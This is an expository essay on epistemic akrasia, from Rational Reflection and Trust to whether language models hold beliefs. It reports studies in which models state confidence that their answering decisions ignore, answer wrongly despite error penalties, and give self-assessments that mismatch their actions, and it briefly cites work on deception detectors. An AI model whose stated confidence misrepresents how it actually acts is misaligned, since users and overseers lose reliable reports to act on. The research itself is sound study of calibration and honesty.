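Pr now stands for one complete set of credences that might be ideal. Chloe has three such sets to consider, one for each position she thinks possible. Given that the set for 20 is ideal, the probability of "the hand is at 20" is 1 on both sides. Given that the set for 19 or 21 is ideal, it is 0 on both sides. Her credence should therefore be 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, which it already is.

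Under the new principle, it is still irrational for Sam, the detective, to remain sure that Lucy is the thief after hearing that his late-night reasoning is usually wrong. Learning that the ideal credence in Lucy's guilt was low would give Sam no new evidence that she did it, so supposing that it is low, his own credence should be low too.

A mismatch like Chloe's can arise without poor eyesight. *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst 2018) describes two people who have the same evidence but disagree, and exactly one of them is rational. Selena is 90% confident that she is the rational one. The other person, call him Tom, thinks it equally likely to be either of them. If Selena is rational, the rational credence that she is the rational one is 0.9, and if Tom is rational, it is 0.5. Tom's expectation of the rational credence is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, but his own credence is 0.5.

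Dorst counts any gap between a person's credences and her expectation of the rational credences as akrasia, and shows that such gaps are hard to avoid. She can know that the two should always be equal only if she is certain that she should have no doubt about which credences are rational. So if some doubt about this is reasonable, some akrasia is reasonable too.

### Evidence that points away from the truth

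A small change to the clock produces a much larger gap than the earlier ones. Suppose the ideal credence is one third for the hand's true position and one third for each neighbouring position. Now consider the claim that the hand is at 19 or 21. If the hand is at 20, the claim is false, but the ideal credence in it is two thirds. If the hand is at 19 or 21, the claim is true, but the ideal credence in it is only one third. With the hand at 19, for example, Chloe should divide her credence equally among 18, 19 and 20, and the claim is true at only one of those positions.

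With the hand at 20, Chloe is 67% confident of the claim and 67% confident that she should be only 33% confident of it. She can explain this mismatch, though it looks as bad as Sam's, because she knows that her evidence strongly supports the claim only when the claim is false. Horowitz calls such evidence "falsity-guiding" and holds that akrasia can be rational when people have reason to expect their evidence to be like this. Sam has no such reason, because tiredness makes his reasoning worse but doesn't make his evidence point to the wrong suspect.

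Horowitz's condition doesn't cover every case. In the original version of the clock, the ideal credence in 20 is 0.6 when the hand is at 20 and 0.2 when it is at a neighbouring position. The evidence therefore points towards the truth, yet there is still a gap between 0.6 and 0.44. Weatherson, and separately Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, have argued that the condition is too narrow.

### Trust

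In *Evidence*, Dorst objects that New Rational Reflection permits too much. His argument applies to the second version of the clock. Suppose Chloe can bet a dollar at even odds for or against the claim that the hand is at 19 or 21, or not bet. If the ideal credence is above one half, the ideal choice is to bet for the claim, but the claim is then false. If it is below one half, the ideal choice is to bet against the claim, but the claim is then true. Chloe can therefore be certain that the ideal choice will lose her a dollar, although she could keep it by not betting. Dorst thinks a theory of rationality that allows this can't explain why anyone should follow their evidence.

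He proposes a principle called Trust. Its simplest form replaces the exact value in Rational Reflection with a minimum:

Cr(A | Pr(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

Trust requires one's credence in A to be at least t, supposing that the ideal credence in A is at least t. The full principle requires the same after one takes in any further information. Tom's case shows why it matters that Trust uses "at least t" rather than an exact value. If Tom supposes that the rational credence in Selena's being rational is exactly 0.5, then he must be the rational one, so his credence that she is rational should be 0, not 0.5 as Rational Reflection requires. If he supposes that it is at least 0.5, he learns nothing and can stay at 0.5. If he supposes that it is at least 0.9, Selena must be the rational one, and his credence should be 1. Tom satisfies Trust in each case.

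The Trust principle limits how far belief and self-assessment can diverge. For example, if someone should be at least 90% confident that she should be at least 90% confident of a claim, then she should be at least 81% confident of that claim. Trust also rules out being confident of a claim of the form "A, but I shouldn't be confident of A". Dorst proves that, in a wide range of cases, Trust is equivalent to the idea that people should always expect free evidence to help them make decisions.

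But Trust has the controversial consequence that if a person should be sure of something, she should also be sure that she should be sure of it. Chloe doesn't meet this requirement even in the original version of the clock. She should be certain that the hand is somewhere from 19 to 21, and she is, but she can't be certain that she should be, because the hand might be at 19. In that case, the ideal credence in that range would be only 0.8, with the other 0.2 on 18.

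| State of mind | Rational Reflection | New Rational Reflection | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam: sure of Lucy's guilt, but thinks his evidence doesn't support it | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Tom: 0.5 that Selena is rational, but expects the ideal to be 0.7 | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Chloe with credences of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Chloe with a third for each minute | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |

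### Doubts about what rationality requires

Chloe knows which credences would be rational for each position of the hand. People can also be unsure which theory of rationality is correct. Christensen argues in *Rationality for the Self-Aware* that this uncertainty leads to some akrasia. Dara, for example, is a student whose professors all accept Deductive Purism, the theory that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They agree that beliefs based on past experience are generally accurate, but deny that such beliefs are rational. The professors are intelligent experts with sophisticated arguments, so it is rational for Dara to think they are probably right.

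Dara has also packed a sandwich. He is confident that it won't poison him, because none of his sandwiches ever has. This confidence is irrational according to his professors' theory, but it would be silly to throw the sandwich away, and even the professors would tell him to eat it. Christensen concludes that Dara should remain confident about the sandwich and also believe that his confidence is irrational. Following Horowitz, he says Dara's case differs from Sam's because Sam's tiredness is likely to make him both irrational and inaccurate, whereas Dara has no reason to think that a belief that is irrational under Deductive Purism is any less likely to be true.

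New Rational Reflection handles this case badly. Suppose Dara is 80% confident in Deductive Purism, which tells him to be no more confident that the sandwich is safe than that it is poisonous. Any other theory would have him 99% confident that it is safe. The principle then implies that his credence that it is safe should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.6, and that he should go hungry. Christensen thinks people shouldn't defer even slightly to a theory that separates rationality from truth, and should aim for accurate beliefs rather than beliefs they consider rational.

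An obvious objection is that Deductive Purism is too wrong for Dara to accept rationally. Titelbaum holds that mistakes about what rationality requires are always irrational. Christensen replies with the case of a pilot who loses confidence in a sound deduction because her altitude may be impairing her reasoning. If evidence about her reliability can undermine even a deduction, expert testimony can undermine Dara's grounds for rejecting a false theory, even if he could have worked out that it was false. Christensen grants that Dara's belief may still be imperfect, but thinks it is the best response to his situation. This reply will persuade only people who already think that the pilot should lower her confidence.

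### Rejecting the case or rejecting the principles

Some philosophers keep Rational Reflection and reject the description of the clock case. Stalnaker, Smithies, Salow and Skipper deny, in different ways, that a rational person can be uncertain about what her evidence is or what it supports. If they are right, the ideal credences can't be as described, because those credences leave Chloe unsure which credences are ideal. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* also defends Rational Reflection, on the ground that ideal agents can make random errors but not systematic ones.

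Dorst's best argument against this group comes from disagreement. Two judges hear the same case, apply the same standards and have no other way to learn the truth. If one of them were certain what the evidence supported, she could dismiss the other's lower confidence as a mistake. Most people think she should take it seriously, which makes sense only if she has some doubt about what the evidence supports. Defenders of steadfastness, however, think she can dismiss it.

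Salow gives a less drastic answer in *Elusive Externalism*. Suppose a wall that looks red is either red or white under a red light, and is in fact white. Its appearance supports "the wall is red" to degree 0.9. If the wall were red, the observer would have conclusive evidence that it was, so she expects her evidence to support the claim to degree 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99. Salow accepts that evidence can be akratic in this way but denies that anyone can rationally follow it, because trying to would change what counts as their evidence. He compares it to "it's raining, but I don't believe it's raining", which a person's evidence may support only until she believes it's raining. But he sees no obvious way to extend this solution to cases like the clock.

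Lasonen-Aarnio argues that even New Rational Reflection assumes too much self-knowledge, and that a theory of what evidence supports should contain no principle linking belief to self-assessment. Her view easily handles the cases of Chloe and Dara, but it gives her no grounds to deny that Sam's evidence supports his akratic state, so she has to criticise his disposition to ignore warnings.

A general ban on mismatches is too strong, since it would rule out Tom's reasonable doubt about which of two people is rational. But if every mismatch were acceptable, Aisha could bootstrap, using her own fuel calculations to conclude that her record is perfect. Chloe's akrasia gives her no such opportunity, because her confidence already allows for the mistakes she might be making in a way that Aisha's does not. If Chloe looks at ten clocks and is 0.6 confident of her best guess each time, her confidence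 that all ten guesses are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Aisha's confidence that her ten calculations are all right is about 90%.

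## What would make a language model akratic

People like Sam and Aisha clearly have beliefs, but it is harder to establish that a language model does. Suppose a model that checks software writes that an attacker could exploit a certain function. In response to another prompt about its evidence, it writes that its analysis doesn't justify that conclusion. This is epistemic akrasia only if the model believes both that the function is exploitable and that its evidence doesn't justify this conclusion. Either sentence might not express a belief. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) points out that the model may have written both simply because it received two different prompts.

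### Assertions, confidence and judgments about evidence

People who assert something normally present themselves as believing it. That is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, as the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed, even though both halves could be true. The absurdity goes away when the speaker isn't asserting anything. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pupil, Robin, who reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds, "but I don't believe that."

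Zheng and colleagues asked twelve models whether such sentences made sense. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted them 53 percentage points more often when Robin was reading aloud than when she was making a sincere statement. For an ordinary sentence, the difference was only 6 points. The models distinguished asserting from reciting, but apparently not by working out what Robin believed. They accepted that a speaker might say the sentence in states of mind in which the models would not say it themselves, and some named Moore in most of their reasoning. A model that never contradicts itself in Moore's way may only be following a rule learned from its training text.

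A model may also give answers without asserting them, as a person does when reading aloud. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Unlike the second sentence in the software example, a statement of 60% confidence doesn't even mention the model's evidence. If the evidence supports that level of confidence, the model has nothing to correct. High confidence also doesn't rule out a judgment that the belief is unjustified. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery can be almost certain that it will lose, yet think she isn't justified in simply believing that it will. And a model that reports a critic's objection hasn't necessarily accepted it.

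Akrasia also differs from inconsistency, as the Treaty of Tordesillas example shows.

| Conflict | The model | But it also |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic akrasia | believes the year was 1494 | judges that its evidence doesn't justify this belief |
| Practical akrasia | judges that it should say "I don't know" | answers 1494 |
| Plain inconsistency | believes the year was 1494 | believes the year was 1492 |

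A model that states 70% confidence and answers when a mistake loses ten points breaks the threshold rule, but it is practically akratic only if it also judged that it should abstain. A model that abandons the answer 1494 as soon as a user objects isn't epistemically akratic, because it no longer has the belief.

### What it takes to believe something

Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s that a person's degree of belief is roughly the extent to which she is prepared to act on it. If she will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a treaty dates from 1494, her degree of belief in that date is 0.7. On this view, if a model's stated confidence is 60% but it always acts as if it were certain, it is close to certain and the stated figure is wrong. The model has only one degree of belief in the claim, so its beliefs don't conflict.

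Choices also depend on what the agent wants. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a later account by Robert Stalnaker, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. AI agents built on language models could have beliefs under almost all the theories of belief the paper surveys.

Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often act as if they weren't. He holds that it isn't quite right to say either that they believe this or that they don't. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he defends this view against "intellectualist" accounts, which give more weight to what people sincerely judge. If he is right, a model that says one thing and does another may have no definite belief to be akratic about. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees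 of Belief Shift?*, suggests instead that confidence changes with the situation. Someone may sincerely say that death isn't bad, and still tremble when he is about to die because he has become less sure.

Daniel Greco's theory in *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia* leaves more room for a real conflict. He imagines a gambler who tends to bet on red after ten blacks in a row, but who bets according to the true odds if she reminds herself that each spin is independent. Greco suggests that her mind is fragmented. One system, which works through language, contains the belief that red is no more likely than before, and another contains the belief that red is due. If the second is stronger, she may bet on red even while telling herself that she shouldn't expect it. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes the general phenomenon as having information that can guide some behaviour but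 not all of it.

Greco adds that believing one's evidence supports a claim is just another way of believing the claim, and that the two beliefs differ only in which system produces them. This would make akrasia a hidden form of inconsistency. But he still has to distinguish "I ought not to believe this" from "It isn't true that I ought to believe this", and he does so by the other attitudes each belief conflicts with. Miranda (2022), in *Epistemic Akrasia and Constraints on the Formation of Beliefs*, objects that what a belief conflicts with seems to depend on its content, which Greco says is the same in both cases.

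Kearl uses the case of Smith to raise another problem. Smith thinks a certain belief is rational, but an expert convinces him that he shouldn't think so. If Smith keeps his opinion anyway, he seems akratic, yet both of his attitudes come from the system that works through language. Everything a language model writes might also come from such a system. But Miranda notes that Greco never required one linguistic and one non-linguistic system, and that any two belief systems would be enough.

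It is unclear what the fragments are. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that they don't correspond to anything psychological in the cases where philosophers usually invoke them. This objection is serious if the only evidence for two fragments is the mismatch they are supposed to explain. With a model, though, researchers can look for separate internal states and try changing one at a time.

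### When confidence measurements measure confidence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean literally that it has a mental state that helps to explain its behaviour. Keeling and Street think models may well have such states, but they find the evidence inconclusive and think the usual measurements could be wrong even if the states exist.

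A single stated confidence depends partly on chance, because the model picks its words at random from a range of likely ones. Repeating the question helps, but the results depend on settings the researcher chooses, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. Suppose that each date is a single token and that, at a temperature of 1, a model answers 1494 in 70% of runs and 1492 in the rest. At a temperature of 0.5, the share for 1494 rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, although the model itself has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest keeping the temperature at 1 and sampling from all possible words, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies match the model's confidence even then.

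Because token probabilities apply to words rather than claims, an obvious way to get a confidence from them is to ask a yes-or-no question, add up the probabilities of all the words that mean "yes", do the same for "no", and calculate:

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.10, the formula gives 0.875. But the model might also give "probably" a probability of 0.12. "Probably" also answers the question, but the formula ignores it. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 70% chance of saying "yes". Even if there were one, rewording the question could change the result.

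Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that Ramsey's bets can reveal a model's beliefs. Researchers can promise to pay a model for winning bets or for good Brier scores, but it can't receive the money and might not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein would rather look inside the model for a state that represents sentences as true or false. Researchers often search for such a state with a probe, a small separate program trained to read the model's internal activity. To count as a belief, the state should meet four criteria, each to a reasonable degree.

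- Accuracy: it should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know. Herrmann and Levinstein retested a type of probe that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probe had probably learned to detect something other than truth.
- Coherence: if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false, and rewording the sentence shouldn't matter. This isn't enough on its own, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent.
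- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein require this partly for convenience, since a model could keep track of the truth differently in each subject.
- Use: the model should rely on it when choosing what to write. Suppose researchers alter the state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. A model that uses it should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

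The last criterion matters most for akrasia. A probe might find traces of doubt that don't affect what the model says or does, but these wouldn't show that the model judges its belief to be unjustified. The criterion also fits fragmented beliefs awkwardly, because a belief that guides a model's actions but not its words would only partly meet it.

Behaviour now provides more evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes two conditions for treating a number as an agent's belief. The number should contain all the information about the outcome that the agent uses in its decisions, and raising it should never make the agent less likely to take the act that suits that outcome. Smolin and Wilder built both conditions into their statistical model. For the strongest language models, the belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred also predicted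 decisions in subjects and formats left out of the fitting. They admit that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the models have beliefs. Keeling and Street would need more than a number that predicts choices, because they are asking about a state that helps to cause those choices.

### Agolli's double dissociation test

Agolli asks what role each state plays in the agent's work. In the software example, the agent believes that the function is exploitable if it uses this as a premise without reservations and acts on it. If it only works out what would follow to decide what to check next, it has a working hypothesis. The judgment that its conclusion is unjustified should affect how it qualifies its report, whether it asks for verification, and what it says when asked whether the conclusion is established.

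These roles could still belong to a single attitude that the agent expresses inconsistently. To rule this out, Agolli borrows a method from neuropsychology called double dissociation. If one injury impairs speech but not memory, and another impairs memory but not speech, then speech and memory probably rely on separate mechanisms.

Suppose the agent's conclusion is sound, but a critic with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion because of an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that it can't use when assessing itself. Researchers could then change the signal and the critic's record separately.

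| Signal | Critic's record | Keeps the conclusion? | Judges it justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Excellent | Yes | No |
| Weak | Excellent | No | No |
| Strong | Poor | Yes | Yes |

Weakening the signal changes only whether the agent keeps the conclusion, and worsening the critic's record changes only its self-assessment. If the agent had just one attitude, both answers should change together. The test would also answer Norby's objection in this case, because the mismatch would no longer be the only evidence for two systems.

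Researchers can already strengthen or suppress internal states, but nobody has yet shown that a model has this split. Passing the test also wouldn't show that the two states are beliefs, since a thermostat and a smoke alarm in the same house would pass it. Agolli's conditions about the states' roles are therefore needed too. Agolli accepts that the conflict might be between two processes rather than two attitudes of one agent. It would then not strictly be akrasia, but designers would still have to decide which process should override the other.

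### Rival explanations of a mismatch

Suppose again that a model reports 70% confidence in the answer 1494 and gives that answer, although a mistake loses ten points. A researcher should consider several other explanations before calling the model akratic, and more than one of them may be true.

- It misreported its confidence. If its confidence is really 95%, it should answer at penalties up to 19 points and abstain at higher ones. Its choices would then all fit the same number, and only the stated one would be wrong.
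- Its belief changed between prompts. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If this is the explanation, the mismatch should disappear when the model states its confidence and makes its decision after the same reasoning.
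- It sees the stakes differently. It may, for instance, treat "I don't know" as a failure to help, although the prompt gives it a score of zero. Its choices should then change when the researcher describes the same payoffs as points, money or harm to patients, while its stated confidence stays the same.
- It failed to work out the best act. Asked what anyone with 70% confidence should do at this penalty, it would give the wrong advice. Once it saw that answering has an expected score of −2.3, it would abstain.
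- It has weak control over its actions. It may decide to abstain and then answer out of habit. Miranda quotes a similar example from António Zilhão, in which a diner decides on an unfamiliar sweet but, to the diner's own surprise, takes a piece of fruit. Zilhão calls this akrasia, but a diner who swaps the fruit for the sweet on noticing has arguably just made a slip. A model with this problem should likewise withdraw its answer when it gets the chance.
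- It is akratic. In the practical case, it judges that it should abstain and is able to, but answers and stands by the answer while still making that judgment. In the epistemic case, it keeps using 1494 as a premise while its judgment that the belief is unjustified leads it to qualify its reports and ask for checks. The double dissociation test should then show that the belief and the judgment can change separately.

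## Whether models decline to answer when errors are penalised

A model that answers 1494 with 70% confidence, when the penalty for a wrong date is ten points, may have made an isolated mistake. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published RiskEval, an experiment that tested whether models do this regularly. They told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, varied it from 0.1 to 100 points, and recorded whether each model answered and what confidence it stated.

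### The RiskEval experiment

The prompt addressed the model as a careful expert test-taker and gave the scoring behind the threshold rule, including the penalty λ. It then asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. Only λ changed between runs. The prompt didn't give the threshold, so the model had to work out that, with a penalty of 10, it should answer only if it was at least about 91% confident.

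The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder than either. Most of the models were small or fast ones from 2025, such as GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash. The rest included larger open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

Wang and colleagues compared each choice with the one that the threshold rule recommends for the model's stated confidence, c. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the two agree. Normalised regret measures how far the model was from the threshold when they disagree:

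normalised regret = |c − λ/(1 + λ)| if the choice breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise

For an answer at 70% confidence with λ = 10, this is |0.70 − 0.909|, or about 0.21. The expected loss is 2.3 points, and dividing it by 1 + λ (11) also gives about 0.21. Without the division, the largest penalties would dominate any average. Wang and colleagues also divide the models' actual scores by 1 + λ and call the result normalised utility.

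A model can have high policy consistency without using its confidence to decide whether to answer. Suppose a model ignores the penalty, answering every question and always stating 70% confidence. At a penalty of 2, the threshold for answering is 67%, so its policy consistency is perfect. At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and its policy consistency drops to zero.

The real models behaved much like this one. They abstained hardly more often at the highest penalty than at the lowest. On the two harder benchmarks, policy consistency was high up to a penalty of 5 and fell abruptly from 10 onwards. Stated confidence also hardly changed, but this is appropriate because the penalty does not affect whether the treaty dates from 1494.

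Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt in case the models hadn't realised that they were supposed to use their confidence. It told them to use it in deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. Abstention, regret and policy consistency stayed almost the same.

### Bad choices and bad numbers

Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold rule to its stated confidence. The figures below are averages over penalties of 10 and above.

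| Model and benchmark | Stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Utility, own choices | Utility, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.935 | 0.816 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 0.859 | 0.089 | 0.160 | 0.105 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
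| GPT-5-nano, GSM8K | 0.811 | 0.157 | 0.021 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

In the first row, GPT-5-nano appears to act against its own stated confidence. It stated about 50% confidence on average, far below the 91% needed to justify answering at even the smallest of these penalties, yet it answered often enough to score very badly. The threshold rule removes nearly all of the loss by making the model abstain on almost every question. Abstaining on every question would score exactly 0, which is better than any of the ten models scored on Humanity's Last Exam at these penalties, with or without the rule.

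The models' stated confidence on that benchmark was also very inaccurate, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranging from 0.474 to 0.846. Qwen3-Next-Thinking stated an average confidence of 93.5%, though its ECE implies that it was right only about one time in eight. Its normalised regret was tiny because 93.5% is close to the thresholds, yet it lost more than GPT-5-nano did. Acting on its stated confidence would have avoided only about half of that loss. It mainly needed more accurate confidence estimates, whereas GPT-5-nano's estimates were already low enough to justify not answering.

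The GPQA Diamond results are better evidence that models fail to use the information in their stated confidence. GPT-5-mini was fairly well calibrated there, but its choices to answer or decline agreed with the threshold rule on only 16% of questions. Applying the rule turned a clear loss into a very small gain. Gemini 3 Flash and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 show the same pattern, with ECEs of about 0.07.

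On GSM8K, following the rule would have made GPT-5-nano's results slightly worse. The model stated 81% confidence on average but was correct about 97% of the time, so it was right to answer even though its policy consistency was only 2%. A mismatch between stated confidence and action therefore doesn't always mean the action was wrong. In this case, the stated confidence was too low.

Wang and colleagues allow that a model's internal confidence may fit its choices better than its stated confidence does. But at a penalty of 100, answering is justified only above 99% confidence. To answer nearly everything on that basis, the models would have to be almost certain of nearly every answer, including on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong.

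The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for the model's "best answer", which invites a guess, and asked for its confidence afterwards. Unless a model reasons first, it has already answered by the time it states its confidence. The second prompt also failed, but it kept this order, so models might still choose better if they had to assess their confidence first.

### Larger models respond to a stated threshold

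*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions with an added scoring rule. The rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above t. This creates the same incentives as an error penalty, but the rule gives the model the threshold, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

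All four models abstained more as t rose. Stating the scoring rule in the prompt also improved their scores. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4 averaged 0.02 points a question when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and 0.22 when it did, and GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also reports that models abstain more when they are instructed to use a higher confidence threshold. The flat abstention rates in RiskEval therefore don't hold for language models in general.

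The larger models still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, each of the four would have scored higher by always abstaining. At a penalty of 9, they lost between 1.01 and 1.50 points per question, according to figures reprinted in Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). Kalai and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence. But they didn't ask the models how confident they were, and a model that applies the rule to an inflated confidence can lose as many points as one that hardly applies the rule.

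Scores improved when each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, with a disagreement counted as an abstention. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. So the agreement between a model's answers contained information about their reliability that the model hadn't fully used when deciding whether to answer.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

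A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the rule, since the wording of a prompt can produce it too. Moon, an independent researcher, separated the two influences in a study published in November 2026. The main subjects were four small open models, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, each at three stages of its training, which makes twelve versions. Moon gave them up to 1,000 trivia questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule. Some prompts also had a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates on 500 of the questions were:

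| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention by 71 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 did not meaningfully increase abstention with the extra line, and slightly reduced it without the line. Abstention with the line had little room to rise above 93%, but Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

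Other changes of wording had large effects. At t = 0.75 without the extra line, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. An instruction simply to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

A model's choices on the same question sometimes can't fit any single level of confidence. A model that follows the rule and declines a question at t = 0.5 must be at most 50% confident, so it should also decline that question at t = 0.9. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. The stated threshold might have changed the models' confidence, but to explain these choices, a higher threshold would have to make the models more confident.

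Moon then removed the need for the models to judge their own reliability. The prompt showed a model one of its own answers, gave the probability that it was right, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure, a model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The twelve versions averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt mentioned only "a quiz question" and "a candidate answer", with no actual question, so seeing a real question seems to have made the rule harder to apply.

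Of the other models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test, so it could partly apply a threshold to a given probability. But when it had to decide whether to give its own answers, with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. Not knowing how to use a threshold may explain the mismatch in the smallest models, but it is a weaker explanation for Qwen3-14B.

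### Stated confidence and what counts as an abstention

Moon also asked the models how likely their answers were to be right. At thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99, the models answered only 6.2 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. A model that always answered above the threshold and never below it would show a difference of 100 points. This comparison covers ten of the twelve versions because the other two almost never stated a confidence below the threshold.

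The average is small, but individual models err in opposite directions. At t = 0.9, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 60% of questions although its stated confidence was above the threshold, while the final version of SmolLM3 answered 34% although its stated confidence was below it. Tulu 3's choices matched its stated confidence 96% of the time, but only because it nearly always stated high confidence and answered.

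OLMo 3 showed the largest gap between stated confidence and actions. It stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers. Yet with the extra line, it abstained on 97% of questions at t = 0.5, which makes sense only if it was at most 50% confident in nearly all of them. Its choices implied far less confidence than it stated, unlike those of the models in RiskEval. Abstaining was also the better policy, because only 32% of its answers to the questions it declined were right.

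The apparent strength of the link between words and choices depends partly on what counts as an abstention. Moon's main grader, a language model, judged whether each reply attempted an answer. A simpler program searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". At t = 0.75 without the extra line, both methods counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions, and another 7.7% avoided answering but had no such phrase in the first sentence. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all abstentions were of this second kind, so the program found almost none.

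Switching to the program changed the difference from 6.2 points to −3.2, which would mean the models answered slightly less often when their stated confidence was above the threshold. Scores changed too. OLMo 3 lost 0.23 points a question at t = 0.75 by the first method and 0.54 by the second, and most of that gap came from how each method counted abstentions.

The first method is more trustworthy. In a check of 240 replies, its labels matched carefully reviewed ones 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the program. But a reply that gives no answer doesn't always reflect a decision to abstain. About a quarter of OLMo 3's undeclared abstentions had reached the length limit, so the model may simply have run out of space before naming a year.

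### Applying or teaching the threshold

If models don't follow a threshold, a separate program can apply it, as in RiskEval's calculation. Moon took the probability each model gave to "True" when judging its own answer, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, and used questions with known answers to convert it into a calibrated confidence. A program then released the answer only if this confidence exceeded the threshold t. It released 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while the models given the extra line answered 7% to 9% at each threshold. The program scored clearly better at t = 0.5, but its gains at the higher thresholds were small or uncertain.

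But the conversion didn't transfer reliably. When Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less well-known subjects, the program released too many answers and scored worse at t = 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining. A program can guarantee that raising the threshold never produces more answers, but it still needs confidence estimates that are accurate for the questions it is given.

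Moon also trained OLMo 3 to follow the rule, using examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds instead of two, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at 0.75 made it answer 93% of questions. The model had learned to respond to the threshold only in prompts much like those it was trained on.

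### Models from later in 2026

The best models now score much higher when wrong answers are penalised. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, scores abstaining above answering wrongly, and a score of 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. In an early round, Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, found only three models above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus highest at 4.8. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

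Much of this improvement could come from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got 22% wrong and declined 10%. If it had answered the questions it declined and got them all wrong, it would still have scored 36. Testing with only one penalty size also can't show whether a model would decline more often if the penalty were larger.

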